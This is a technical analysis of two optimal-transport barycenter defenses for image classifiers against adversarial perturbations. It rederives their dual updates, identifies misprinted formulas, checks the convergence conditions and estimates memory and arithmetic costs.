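Barycenters computed without entropy can be jagged even when the inputs are smooth. When Cuturi and Peyré averaged two smooth bell curves on a grid of 100 points, the exact solution of the discrete problem was jagged, although its objective value was only 0.002 percent lower than that of the smooth curve they expected. Adding entropy recovered the smooth curve.

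To derive the dual, give every copy its own version $p_k$ of the barycenter, give the penalty another version $p_0$, and require all of them to equal $p$. Attach a multiplier $u_k$ to each copy's requirement and $v$ to the penalty's. The problem can only have a finite minimum over $p$ if $v+\frac1N\sum_k u_k=0$. Minimizing over the separate versions then leaves

$$\min_{u_1,\dots,u_N,\,v}\;\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N H^*_{q_k}(u_k)+J^*(v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v+\frac1N\sum_k u_k=0.$$

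Here $J(p)=\frac\theta2\|p-x\|^2$, and the star marks the convex conjugate, $J^*(v)=\max_p\,\langle v,p\rangle-J(p)$. In the same way, $H^*_q$ is the conjugate of $W_\gamma(\cdot,q)$.

The conjugate of the transport cost is easier to compute than the cost itself. Because the maximum runs over $p$ as well as the plan, the plan's rows no longer have to match a given image, and each column becomes a separate problem. Writing $\alpha=e^{u/\gamma}$ for the entrywise exponential, the solution is

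$$P_{ij}=q_j\,\frac{\alpha_iK_{ij}}{(K\alpha)_j},\qquad \nabla H^*_q(u)=\alpha\odot K\frac{q}{K\alpha},$$

where $\odot$ and the fraction work entry by entry. Each pixel $j$ of the copy divides its brightness among destinations $i$, favoring those with a high dual value $u_i$ and a low cost $C_{ij}$. The gradient adds up what arrives at each destination, so it is itself an image with the same total brightness as the copy.

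For the penalty, the maximum lies at $p=x+v/\theta$, which gives

$$J^*(v)=\langle v,x\rangle+\frac{\|v\|^2}{2\theta}.$$

### The iteration and the printed formulas

The constraint determines $u_N=-Nv-\sum_{k<N}u_k$, so the algorithm only has to update $v$ and the other $u_k$. Let $p_k=\nabla H^*_{q_k}(u_k)$ be the current image from copy $k$, and let $\tau$ be the step size. Cuturi and Peyré take an ordinary gradient step for the transport terms and then a proximal step for the penalty. The proximal step replaces $v$ with the $v'$ that minimizes $\frac12\|v-v'\|^2+\tau J^*(v')$. Setting the derivative to zero and combining the two steps gives

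$$u_k\leftarrow u_k-\frac\tau N(p_k-p_N),\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{v+\tau(p_N-x)}{1+\tau/\theta}.$$

The algorithm stops after a maximum number of iterations and returns the average of the $p_k$. At the exact solution, all the $p_k$ are equal.

The formulas in *Barycentric Defense* differ from this derivation in four places.

| | Printed | Derived |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate of the penalty | $-\|v\|^2/2\gamma+v^\top w$ | $\|v\|^2/2\theta+v^\top x$ |
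| Denominator of the proximal step | $1-\tau/\theta$ | $1+\tau/\theta$ |
| Direction of the step for $u_k$ | $\frac1N p_k-p_N$ | $\frac1N(p_k-p_N)$ |
| Variables in the proximal step | all | $v$ only |

The printed conjugate cannot be right, because a conjugate is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, but $-\|v\|^2$ is concave. The paper also never defines $w$. The letters may come from Subramanyam's *Sinkhorn Adversarial Attack and Defense*, which writes a similar penalty as $\frac\gamma2\|z-w\|^2$. The minus sign appears in the dual that Wong and colleagues use for their attack, but it is correct there because they maximize the dual.

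With the published settings, the error in the denominator changes each step by only four parts in a million. The last two differences matter more. With the printed direction, the $u_k$ keep changing even when all the $p_k$ agree, so the barycenter is not a fixed point of the algorithm. Applying the proximal step to every variable subtracts a multiple of the image from each $u_k$ at every iteration, which also moves the algorithm away from the solution. These may be typos that are not in the code.

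The printed starting values also cause a numerical problem. The algorithm sets $v$ and the free $u_k$ to 1 at every pixel, so with six copies $u_6$ is $-11$ everywhere. With $\gamma=0.02$, this makes $\alpha$ equal to $e^{-550}$, or about $10^{-239}$. Single-precision arithmetic, the default in PyTorch, which the authors used, rounds this to zero, and the formula then divides by zero. *Computational Optimal Transport* describes the standard remedy for small $\gamma$, working with logarithms. Double precision would also avoid the division by zero at the first step.

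### Settings and their visible effects

Subramanyam and Raj test two sets of copies. The larger, B6, consists of the input, rotations of 2 and 3 degrees in both directions, and a three-pixel shift. B4 leaves out the 3-degree rotations. The transport cost counts horizontal and vertical pixel steps. Following Wong and colleagues, Subramanyam and Raj limit transport to a 7-by-7 window, so brightness can move at most three pixels along each axis, which is just enough for the three-pixel shift.

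The paper shows how the barycenter of a sample image changes with each parameter, but gives no accuracy figures for the alternative settings.

| Parameter | Main setting | Other values shown | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$, weight of entropy | 0.02 | 0.01, 1, 5 | increasing it degrades the image |
| $\theta$, weight of closeness to the input | 100,000 | 1,000; 10,000; 1 million; 10 million | lowering it blurs the image; raising it leaves reasonable quality |
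| $\tau$, step size | 0.2 | 0.005, 0.05, 1, 5 | a large value degrades the image |

The text describes all three alternative values of $\gamma$ as increases, so the 0.01 in the caption is probably a misprint.

The kernel explains the effect of $\gamma$, because it heavily blurs the copies before the first update and blurs them more when $\gamma$ is larger. At $\gamma=1$, a one-pixel move has weight $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, relative to staying put. With the constant starting values, each pixel keeps only 23 percent of its brightness and spreads the rest over the window. At $\gamma=5$ it keeps 4 percent, which is close to an even spread over all 49 pixels.

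At the main setting, a one-pixel move has a weight of $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, so entropy causes practically no blur at the start. It also provides little of the smoothing that stabilized Cuturi and Peyré's example. They used $\gamma=0.01$ but rescaled the costs to a median of 1. With squared distance on their grid, a one-step move then has a weight of about 0.89.

A small $\gamma$ does not guarantee a nearly exact solution. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (2018) proves that the excess cost of the entropic solution falls exponentially as $\gamma$ shrinks, but the rate depends on the gap in cost between the best plan and the next-best corner of the set of allowed plans. For images this gap can be tiny, because rerouting a little brightness hardly changes the total cost.

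### Why the iteration starts at the pixel mean

The paper does not discuss the consequences of these settings, but they can be worked out from the derived updates. The results are predictions about the algorithm, not measurements of the code.

At the start, every $u_k$ is constant across the image, so no destination is favored. Almost all brightness stays where it is, each $p_k$ equals its copy $q_k$, and the output is the pixel mean, whose filtering effect the previous section described. Brightness moves only when the dual values of neighboring pixels differ by about 1, the transport cost between them. If a pixel has one neighbor with a higher dual value, the share of its brightness that moves there is as follows.

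| Difference in dual value | Share of brightness moved |
|---|---|
| 0 | $2\times10^{-20}$ percent |
| 0.8 | 0.005 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.7 percent |
| 1.0 | 50 percent |
| 1.1 | 99.3 percent |

Until some difference gets close to 1, the images $p_k$ stay fixed and the dual values change by almost the same amount at every step. Wang (2026) proves in *Effective dynamics of the Sinkhorn algorithm in the regime of low entropy regularization* that the Sinkhorn algorithm behaves this way when the entropy term is small. The dual values move along nearly straight lines while the plan stays almost constant, and then the plan jumps. Wang also observes this pattern experimentally for gradient flow on the semi-dual, which is closely related to the method used here, and notes that the straight phases can be too short to notice in large problems.

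The length of the first phase depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper does not give. The paper defines transport between probability vectors, so the images may be scaled to sum to 1, but Subramanyam argues against such scaling in a related manuscript because it loses information. For a 32-by-32 color channel at half brightness, scaling divides every pixel value by 512 and makes the dual values change 512 times more slowly.

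The updates give a prediction for B6 at a place where the difference between two copies changes by 0.1 from one pixel to the next, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale. This assumes the shifted copy comes last, as in the paper's list.

| | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | Pixel values summing to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations before the shifted copy starts to change | about 7 | about 3,700 |
| Iterations before the rotated copies start to change | about 300 | about 150,000 |

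The shifted copy changes first because $u_N$ contains $v$ multiplied by $N$. It moves toward the input because $v$ accumulates the difference between $p_N$ and $x$. With unscaled pixel values, a few dozen iterations would undo much of the shift, at least near strong edges, and leave the rotated copies unchanged. The output would be close to an average of the input and its slightly rotated copies, and this averaging removes little noise near the center of the image.

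The step size is also a problem for unscaled images. Cuturi and Peyré's convergence guarantee requires $\tau<2/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. For B6 with pixel values up to 1, a direct calculation gives $L\le350$, so the guarantee covers steps up to about 0.006. The published step of 0.2 is about 35 times larger and can make brightness jump back and forth between neighboring pixels. If the image is scaled to sum to 1, its pixel values are much smaller, and the same step is well within the limit unless brightness is concentrated in a few pixels.

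### How close the exact solution is to the attacked image

If the algorithm ran to convergence, the noise would return. At the solution, $p=x+v/\theta$, so the defense can change a pixel by the attacker's full budget of 8/255 only if $v$ reaches about 3,100 there. But $v$ cannot get nearly that large. Moving some of $p$'s brightness by one pixel changes its transport cost to any copy by at most one unit per unit moved, so $v$ can differ by at most about 1 between neighboring pixels. Opposite corners of a CIFAR-10 image are 62 steps apart, and $v$ averages to zero when the input and copies have equal total brightness, so no entry of $v$ can exceed about 62. No pixel can then change by more than 0.0006, which is a fiftieth of the attacker's budget and less than one gray level in an 8-bit image.

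The one-unit rule can fail where the 7-by-7 window forbids a long move, but a cruder bound still holds. The closeness penalty is zero at the input, so the minimizer's penalty is at most the amount by which it reduces the transport cost. If we ignore the gaps at the borders, every copy is within about three steps per unit of brightness of the input, so the root-mean-square change is at most about 1.4/255.

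Scaling the image to sum to 1 weakens the output's tie to the input by a factor of 512. Even then, where the one-unit rule holds, the defense can change the contrast between neighboring pixels by at most 1.3/255. A checkerboard perturbation of plus and minus 8/255 has a contrast of 16/255, so the exact solution would remove at most 8 percent of it. It could remove more of a smoother perturbation, because $v$ can build up over several pixels.

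With the published $\theta$, any substantial reduction of fine noise must therefore come from stopping early or from code that differs from the text. The paper gives no iteration count, and its sensitivity study is ambiguous. If the images are unscaled, the exact solution could change the contrast between neighboring pixels by only a quarter of a gray level even at $\theta=1{,}000$, far too little for the reported blur. If the images are scaled, the blur at low $\theta$ makes sense. But $\theta$ enters the iteration only through the factor $1+\tau/\theta$, which at $\theta=1{,}000$ changes $v$ by 0.02 percent per step and would need roughly 5,000 steps to have a large effect. The pictures thus suggest either long runs on scaled images or a different use of $\theta$ in the code.

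Subramanyam and Raj have published an implementation for all four of their datasets, so running it could settle the matter. The run would need to record the pixel scale, the number of iterations, and the output's distance from both the pixel mean and the attacked input. If the output stays at the pixel mean, the B6 barycenter should show a copy of the picture shifted by three pixels, at a sixth of full strength. If running the derived updates to convergence still removes most of a checkerboard perturbation, the derivation is wrong.

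## Computing the Beckman barycenter

Subramanyam's 2023 method drops the entropy term and the transport plan, and describes transport as a flow between neighboring pixels. The idea comes from Martin Beckmann's early-1950s model of trade across a two-dimensional region. In *Structurally Stable Transport Flows and Patterns of Location*, Puu compares the model's central condition to the conservation law for a moving fluid.

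### Transport as a flow between neighbors

Unlike a transport plan, Beckmann's form records only how much brightness crosses from each pixel to the next, not where each unit starts and ends. Let $M_x[i,j]$ be the amount that moves from pixel $(i,j)$ to its neighbor in the $x$ direction, with a negative value for movement the other way, and let $M_y[i,j]$ be the same for the $y$ direction. The discrete divergence is what leaves a pixel minus what arrives:

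$$\mathrm{div}(M)[i,j]=M_x[i,j]-M_x[i-1,j]+M_y[i,j]-M_y[i,j-1].$$

All flows across the border of the image are zero, so no brightness enters or leaves the frame. The distance between images $p$ and $q$ is then the smallest total flow that turns one into the other:

$$W_1(p,q)=\min_M\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{M_x[i,j]^2+M_y[i,j]^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{div}(M)=p-q.$$

The constraint means that flow is "created" where $p$ exceeds $q$ and "absorbed" where $q$ exceeds $p$ (*Optimal Transport in Economics*, 2026).

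The earlier example of a bar moving one pixel to the right, from $(½,½,0,0)$ to $(0,½,½,0)$, had two optimal plans. Both send ½ from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and ½ from pixel 2 to pixel 3, so they are the same flow in Beckmann's form. The flow's divergence is $(½,0,-½,0)$, the first image minus the second, and the total flow is 1, which equals $W_1$.

A transport plan for one 32-by-32 color channel has more than a million entries, while the Beckman flow has about 2,000. Lee, Bertrand and Rozell (2019) point out in *Parallel Unbalanced Optimal Transport Regularization for Large-scale Imaging Problems* that this saving, unlike the one from entropic regularization, does not reduce accuracy.

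Li, Ryu and colleagues show in *A Parallel Method for Earth Mover's Distance* that measuring the flow by its Euclidean length, as above, makes the transport cost the straight-line distance, while measuring it by $|M_x|+|M_y|$ makes the cost the distance covered in horizontal and vertical steps. Subramanyam defines the earth mover's distance with the horizontal-and-vertical cost but measures flows by Euclidean length, so the algorithm uses straight-line distance.

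### The objective

Carlier and colleagues write the standard $W_1$ barycenter problem with one flow per input image. Subramanyam uses two inputs, the copies $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ rotated by 4 degrees either way, and adds two terms:

$$\min_{M_1,M_2,r_1,r_2,\mu}\;\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(\|M_i\|_{2,1}+\alpha\|r_i\|_1\big)+\beta\|\mu\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{div}(M_i)+\mu_i-\mu=r_i.$$

Here $\|M_i\|_{2,1}$ is the total flow defined above, and $\mu$ is the barycenter. The residual $r_i$ is brightness that the method creates or destroys instead of moving, with a penalty of $\alpha$ per unit. Lee and colleagues designed this residual for tracking objects in video. If a radar target disappears between two frames, scaling both frames to the same total brightness would artificially brighten the remaining targets. Rotated copies have a milder version of this problem because rotation cuts off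 corners. The last term penalizes each unit of brightness in the barycenter by $\beta$ to keep its values from growing arbitrarily large.

With the published $\alpha=1$, destroying a unit of brightness and creating it elsewhere adds 2 to the objective, so moving it more than two pixels is never optimal. A two-pixel range is enough for most of the picture, since even the corners of a CIFAR-10 image move by only about 1.5 pixels.

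Before solving the problem, Subramanyam lets the copies themselves change. Adjusted copies $\mu_i'$ replace $\mu_i$ in the constraints, and the objective gains the term

$$\frac1{2\rho}\sum_{i=1}^2\|\mu_i'-\mu_i\|^2.$$

The paper prints these norms without squares, but the updates make sense only if the norms are squared. The paper says the squared-norm term makes the objective strongly convex, but it does so only in the adjusted copies, not in the flows or the barycenter. Lee and colleagues use the same term in a single step that an outer algorithm repeats, and the repetition removes the term's influence on the final answer. Subramanyam solves the problem once, so the term still influences the answer.

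### One iteration

The Chambolle-Pock method solves problems that minimize over some variables and maximize over others. Subramanyam gives each constraint a multiplier $u_i$, with one value per pixel. Each iteration lowers the objective in the image variables and then raises it in the multipliers, with step sizes $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$.

1. **Flows:** $M_i\leftarrow\mathrm{shrink}_{\tau_1}(M_i+\tau_1\nabla u_i)$. The shrinkage shortens the flow vector at each pixel by $\tau_1$, and replaces it with zero if it was shorter than that. A flow that is zero therefore stays zero until $u_i$ changes by more than 1 between neighboring pixels, which is the price of moving a unit of brightness by one pixel.
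2. **Adjusted copies:** $\mu_i'\leftarrow\max\Big\{0,\;\dfrac{\rho\tau_1\mu_i+\mu_i'-\tau_1u_i}{1+\rho\tau_1}\Big\}$. This takes a weighted mean of the original copy and the previous adjusted copy, corrects it by the multiplier, and raises negative values to zero.
3. **Created or destroyed brightness:** $r_i\leftarrow\mathrm{shrink}_{\alpha\tau_1}(r_i+\tau_1u_i)$. The shrinkage moves each value toward zero by $\alpha\tau_1$, so a zero residual stays zero until $|u_i|$ exceeds $\alpha$.
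4. **Barycenter:** $\mu\leftarrow\mathrm{shrink}_{\beta\tau_1}(\mu+\tau_1(u_1+u_2))$. Every iteration takes $\beta\tau_1$ off each bright pixel, and the multipliers have to put it back.
5. **Multipliers:** $u_i\leftarrow u_i+\tau_2(2c_i^{\text{new}}-c_i^{\text{old}})$, where $c_i=\mathrm{div}(M_i)+\mu_i'-\mu-r_i$ is the amount by which the current values violate the constraint. The factor of 2 extrapolates from the last two iterations.

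The published settings are $\rho=0.5$, $\tau_1=0.1$, $\tau_2=\alpha=\beta=1$ and 200 iterations.

The paper omits $-\mu$ from step 5. Without this term, the barycenter would have no effect on the constraints that define it and would keep growing wherever $u_1+u_2$ stayed above $\beta$. Lee and colleagues include every variable in the corresponding step, so the omission is probably a misprint.

Step 2 contains a second discrepancy. Setting the derivative of the printed objective to zero gives the printed update with $1/\rho$ in place of $\rho$, so the two agree only at $\rho=1$. The printed update solves a problem with the penalty $\frac\rho2\|\mu_i'-\mu_i\|^2$. At $\rho=0.5$, this penalty is a quarter as strong as the one in the objective. Lee and colleagues print the same mismatch, so Subramanyam may have carried it over.

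### Why the barycenter darkens

Consider one pixel with the same value $m$ in both copies, and ignore transport. At the published settings it is cheapest for both adjusted copies to equal the barycenter, with no residual. The printed objective then reduces to $\beta\mu+(\mu-m)^2/\rho$, and the printed update solves $\beta\mu+\rho(\mu-m)^2$. As long as the results are not negative, the minimizers are

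$$\mu=m-\frac{\beta\rho}{2}\quad\text{(objective)},\qquad \mu=m-\frac{\beta}{2\rho}\quad\text{(update)}.$$

The first darkens the pixel by 0.25 and the second by 1. The original objective, which kept the copies fixed, would not have darkened it, because lowering $\mu$ by one unit reduces the objective by $\beta=1$ but requires destroying one unit in each copy, which adds $2\alpha=2$.

How much this matters depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the paper does not state.

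| Pixel values | Effect under the objective | Effect under the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | a quarter of the brightness range lost | black |
| 0 to 255 | a quarter of a gray level lost | one gray level lost |
| image sums to 1 | black | black |

The last row assumes an ordinary photograph, in which no pixel holds a quarter of the total brightness. Subramanyam shows barycenters of images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and describes the difference from the originals as imperceptible apart from black borders. This suggests that the pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, or that the code differs from the formulas.

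### When transport plays no part

The one-pixel calculation extends to whole images, and the result bears directly on the claim that transport suppresses noise. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the two copies differ by less than 0.35 at every pixel. With the published weights, the exact solution of the printed objective is then

$$\mu=\max\{0,\;q-0.25\},\qquad q=\tfrac12(\mu_1+\mu_2).$$

This is the pixel mean, darkened by a constant. All flows and residuals are zero.

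To check this, take the multipliers $u_1=\frac12+(\mu_1-\mu_2)$ and $u_2=\frac12-(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. They add up to $\beta$, so step 4 does not change the barycenter. They lie between 0.15 and 0.85, below $\alpha$, so step 3 creates no residual. Each changes by less than 0.7 between neighboring pixels in either direction, or 0.99 with both directions combined, so step 1 creates no flow. The adjusted copies $\mu_i-\rho u_i$ both equal $q-0.25$, or zero where that is negative. Because these inequalities are strict, no other solution exists.

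Changing a copy by 8/255 at one pixel adds $(8/255)^2$, or about 0.001, to the objective. Moving the same amount of brightness to the next pixel adds 8/255, or about 0.03. Minimizing the objective therefore removes small differences by adjusting the copies and uses transport for large ones, such as those at sharp edges. Elsewhere, the Beckman barycenter filters noise exactly as the pixel mean of rotated copies does, wherever the darkening leaves the pixel above zero. This filtering is weak near the center of the image.

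If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the same limit is 0.35 gray levels, which a perturbation of 8 gray levels easily exceeds. The method can then transport brightness between pixels, and different $W_1$ minimizers tie again. Darker images also tie because the method can destroy brightness. For example, suppose two neighboring pixels have values $b+h$ and $b-h$ in the first copy and the reverse in the second. Under the original objective, setting both pixels to the darker value, $b-h$, costs $2b+2h$, the same as choosing either noisy copy or the noise-free pair with $b$ at both pixels.

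The weights also explain the black borders. Where only one copy has a black wedge left by its rotation, a pixel mean would have half the brightness of the picture. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, however, the penalty for destroying the brightness in one copy is no greater than the penalty for keeping it in the barycenter, and the quadratic term favors black. The exact solution is therefore black there on both scales, unless brightness flows in from nearby. Since the two rotations leave wedges in different places, this affects about 6 percent of a 32-by-32 image.

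The brightness penalty could also explain Subramanyam's toy example, in which the barycenter of a noisy Gaussian blob looked cleaner than its input. With values from 0 to 1, the penalty erases everything below 0.25 in the pixel mean. This completely removes faint noise on the dark background, even without transport or averaging. It would also remove such noise around a handwritten digit on black, but not noise on a bright photograph.

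### The convergence theorem

Subramanyam's first theorem states that the iteration converges if

$$\tau_1\tau_2(\Lambda+3)<1,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the grid Laplacian, the operator that takes the gradient of an image and then its divergence. *Variable smoothing for convex optimization problems using stochastic gradients* (2019) gives the norm of the discrete gradient as $\sqrt8$, and $\Lambda$ is the square of this norm. For a 32-by-32 grid the exact value is $8\cos^2(\pi/64)$, or 7.98. The published steps give $0.1\times1\times10.98\approx1.10$, so they do not meet the theorem's own condition.

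The 3 in the condition also needs correcting. It comes from Lee and colleagues, whose single constraint contains three image variables besides the flow. Subramanyam's formulation has two constraints that share one barycenter, but the proof treats the barycenter as a separate variable in each. Accounting for the shared barycenter gives $\Lambda+4$, which raises the product to 1.20.

The iteration converges anyway, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the improved conditions for some primal-dual algorithms* (2022) raises the limit for the Chambolle-Pock method from 1 to 4/3 and shows that no larger limit works for every problem. *The Chambolle–Pock method converges weakly with θ>1/2 and τσ‖L‖²<4/(1+2θ)* (Banert, Upadhyaya and Giselsson, 2023) proves the same limit in a more general setting. The published step sizes are within this limit, provided that step 5 includes the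 barycenter. With step 2 as printed, the iteration converges to the solution with the weaker penalty.

Subramanyam's second theorem bounds the primal-dual gap, a measure of distance from the solution, for the average of the first $N$ iterates. The bound falls in proportion to $1/N$. The paper omits the proof and gives a step-size condition that the published settings violate by a factor of about 12, apparently because the condition squares a quantity that is already a square. Banert and colleagues prove the $1/N$ rate under the 4/3 limit, so this conclusion also holds.

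### Whether 200 iterations are enough

Neither theorem implies that 200 iterations are enough. Li and colleagues used about 1,000 iterations to compute the distance between two discs on a 32-by-32 grid and 2,000 on a 64-by-64 grid. They attribute the increase to information travelling roughly one pixel per iteration. Their discs were far apart, but a barycenter of rotated copies requires moving mass only short distances, so its flows may converge sooner.

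Brightness can take longer than the flows. Li and colleagues start all their variables at zero, as do Lee and colleagues. Subramanyam gives no starting values, but if the defense also starts at zero, the updates predict what happens in a flat area of value $m$ on the 0-to-255 scale. The multipliers $u_1$ and $u_2$ are equal there, so call both $u$. Each iteration adds $0.2u-0.1$ to the barycenter and $0.1u-0.1$ to each residual. Hence $\mu-2r$ grows by exactly 0.1 per iteration, while $\mu+r$ approaches $m$ much faster. After 200 iterations,

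$$\mu\approx\frac{2m+20}{3}.$$

A mid-gray area with $m=128$ would have reached only about 92, with the rest of its brightness still in the residual, and would need roughly 1,300 iterations to reach the exact solution. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same area settles in well under 200 iterations.

Subramanyam's parameter study shows one sample image under different settings and gives no accuracy figures.

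| Parameter | Values shown | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_2$ | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 | larger values brighten the barycenter |
| $\tau_1$ | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 | larger values darken it |
| iterations | 10, 50, 100, 200 | fewer iterations darken it |

Subramanyam concludes that the barycenter is robust to these choices, since only changes by an order of magnitude substantially change its appearance. But none of the three parameters appears in the objective, so unless the objective has more than one optimal solution, a converged result cannot depend on them and at least some of these runs had not converged. For $\tau_1=\tau_2=1$, the product in the convergence condition is about 12, far above the limit of 4/3.

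Starting from zero would explain why fewer iterations give a darker image, but not the row for $\tau_1$. Very small steps from zero would also leave the image dark, and Subramanyam reports the opposite. The published code should show which starting values and pixel scale the experiments used. Logging the flows $M_i$ during a run would also show how much of the barycenter comes from transport.

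## What a barycenter costs to compute

Subramanyam introduced the Beckman barycenter largely to save computation, writing that the computation needed for ordinary transport barycenters grows exponentially with the number of copies. Neither defense paper reports how long its barycenter takes to compute. Counting the stored numbers and arithmetic operations gives a rough estimate, which can be checked against published timings of related solvers. The counts below treat each color channel as a separate transport problem.

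### Memory

For a channel with $n$ pixels, a full transport plan has $n^2$ entries for each copy. The 7-by-7 window that Subramanyam and Raj use reduces this to at most 49 entries per pixel, and a Beckmann flow has two per pixel.

| Image size | Pixels per channel | Full plan | Plan within a 7-by-7 window | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 1.05 million | 50,176 | 2,048 |
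| 64 × 64 (Tiny ImageNet) | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 200,704 | 8,192 |
| 224 × 224 (a common size for ImageNet classifiers) | 50,176 | 2.5 billion | 2.5 million | 100,352 |

At four bytes per entry, a full plan takes 4 megabytes for a CIFAR-10 channel and 10 gigabytes at 224 by 224.

Neither defense needs to store a transport plan. The entropic iteration stores one dual value per pixel for each copy and one for the penalty, and it can use the same 49 kernel weights at every pixel. The Beckman iteration stores eleven numbers per pixel, five for each of the two copies and one for the barycenter. The window in the 2022 method had already made the computation per iteration proportional to $n$, so the reduction in complexity from $O(n^2)$ to $O(n)$ that Subramanyam attributes to the flow formulation is correct only relative to a full plan.

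But the window has to grow with the image. At 224 by 224, a 3-degree rotation moves a corner by almost six pixels along each axis, so the window must be 13 by 13, with 169 entries per pixel. The flow still needs only two entries per pixel, although its weights would have to change. A 4-degree rotation moves the same corner by 11 pixels, far beyond the two-pixel range set by the published $\alpha=1$.

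### Arithmetic

*Learning to Generate Wasserstein Barycenters* (Lacombe, Digne and colleagues, 2021) reports that exact solvers for a single transport problem typically take time proportional to $n^3\log n$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about $10^{10}$ operations for a CIFAR-10 channel and $2\times10^{15}$ for a 224-by-224 channel.

In the entropic method, most of the work is multiplying the kernel $K$ by an image, which happens twice per copy in every iteration. With a full kernel, each multiplication takes $n^2$ steps. The cost used in the 2022 paper allows a shortcut, because it adds horizontal and vertical distance and the kernel therefore factors:

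$$e^{-(|\Delta x|+|\Delta y|)/\gamma}=e^{-|\Delta x|/\gamma}\,e^{-|\Delta y|/\gamma}.$$

The solver can process the rows first and then the columns. With a 7-by-7 window, this takes 14 multiplications per pixel instead of 49. Without a window, a square image of $n$ pixels takes $2n^{3/2}$ multiplications in total instead of $n^2$.

The five steps of the Beckman iteration together take roughly 75 basic operations per pixel for two copies. The table compares one iteration of each method on a color image. The entropic figures include only multiplications by the kernel.

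| Method | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, six copies, full kernel | 38 million | 91 billion |
| Entropic, six copies, 7-by-7 window | 1.8 million | 89 million |
| Entropic, six copies, window, rows then columns | 0.5 million | 25 million |
| Beckman, two copies | 0.2 million | 11 million |

The row-and-column version would need about as much arithmetic per iteration as the Beckman method if it used two copies instead of six, so the remaining difference in the table comes mainly from the number of copies.

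Computing a Beckman barycenter of a CIFAR-10 image takes about 46 million operations over 200 iterations. A single pass through WideResNet-34-10, the 34-layer network that Subramanyam uses for most CIFAR-10 experiments, takes about 6.7 billion multiplications, so the barycenter adds less than 1 percent to the arithmetic. It may add much more to the waiting time, because each iteration depends on the result of the one before and a graphics processor can't run them in parallel. Processing many images together makes up for some of this delay, but doesn't help with a single query.

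The computation per iteration is linear in $n$, but the number of iterations may also grow with $n$. Li and colleagues needed about twice as many iterations when they doubled the side of their grid. If that pattern held here, total computation would grow like $n^{3/2}$. Starting from the pixel mean instead of zero should avoid most of the extra iterations that bright areas need on the 0-to-255 scale.

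The pixel mean of two equally weighted and equally bright copies is an exact $W_1$ barycenter of them, and computing it takes one addition and one halving per pixel. The defenses need an iterative solver only for the terms they add to the transport cost. When the exact Beckman solution with those terms is still the darkened pixel mean, the solver uses 46 million operations to approximate a result that about 10,000 would give exactly.

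### Does the cost grow exponentially with the number of copies?

Subramanyam cites *On the complexity of the optimal transport problem with graph-structured cost* (Fan, Haasler and colleagues, 2021) for the claim of exponential growth. That paper gives an exponential bound for a more general problem and a linear bound for barycenters.

The general problem is multimarginal transport, which matches $N$ images at once. Its plan has an entry for every way of choosing one pixel from each image, so for images of $n$ pixels it has $n^N$ entries. The best bound Fan and colleagues list for solving it to accuracy $\epsilon$ is proportional to $N^3n^N/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a barycenter on a fixed set of points, they list $Nn^2/\epsilon^2$.

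The difference comes from the structure of the cost. In a barycenter problem, brightness travels between the barycenter and each copy, but never directly between two copies. The barycenter on the pixel grid is therefore the solution of an ordinary linear program with one plan per copy:

$$\min_{p,\;P^1,\dots,P^N\ge0}\;\sum_{k=1}^N\lambda_k\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P^k_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jP^k_{ij}=p_i,\qquad\sum_iP^k_{ij}=(q_k)_j.$$

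The fixed-support linear program has $Nn^2+n$ variables for $N$ copies of an image channel with $n$ pixels. For a CIFAR-10 channel, where $n=1{,}024$, each extra copy adds about a million variables to this program but multiplies the size of the multimarginal plan by 1,024.

| Copies | Barycenter program | Multimarginal plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 million | 1.0 million |
| 4 | 4.2 million | $1.1\times10^{12}$ |
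| 6 | 6.3 million | $1.2\times10^{18}$ |

An entropic solver benefits from the same structure. Suppose it needs the total weight of all combinations of source pixels that send brightness to barycenter pixel $i$. With $b^k$ as the scaling factors for copy $k$, the sum over combinations splits into a product:

$$\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_N}\;\prod_{k=1}^N K_{ij_k}b^k_{j_k}=\prod_{k=1}^N\Big(\sum_jK_{ij}b^k_j\Big).$$

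The left side has $n^N$ terms, while the right side needs only $N$ sums of $n$ terms each.

The Beckman defense uses two copies, so even in the general problem its multimarginal plan would have $n^2$ entries, the same as one ordinary transport plan. Exponential growth would therefore not have been an obstacle.

### Where barycenters really are hard

Barycenters become hard to compute when their brightness may lie anywhere in space and the number of inputs and the dimension of the space both grow. Under squared distance, the best meeting point for one point from each input is their weighted mean, so $N$ inputs of $n$ points each give up to $n^N$ candidate positions. *Wasserstein barycenters can be computed in polynomial time in fixed dimension* (Altschuler and Boix-Adserà, 2020) shows how to avoid listing them all. The dual of the multimarginal program has $n^N$ constraints but only $nN$ variables,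 and the paper's algorithm uses the geometry of the points to quickly find a violated constraint or confirm that none exists. In $d$ dimensions, its running time is $(nN)^d$ times a polynomial in the size of the input. The approach extends to $W_1$ barycenters with either Euclidean or Manhattan distance.

The exponent $d$ can't be removed in general. Altschuler and Boix-Adserà (2021), in *Wasserstein barycenters are NP-hard to compute*, proved that no algorithm can compute a barycenter in time polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of points and the dimension together, unless P = NP. They reduce from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ vertices that are all connected to one another, by turning each vertex into points in a space whose dimension grows with the graph. Under a slightly stronger assumption, computing the minimum cost to a given additive accuracy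 is also hard, including for $W_1$.

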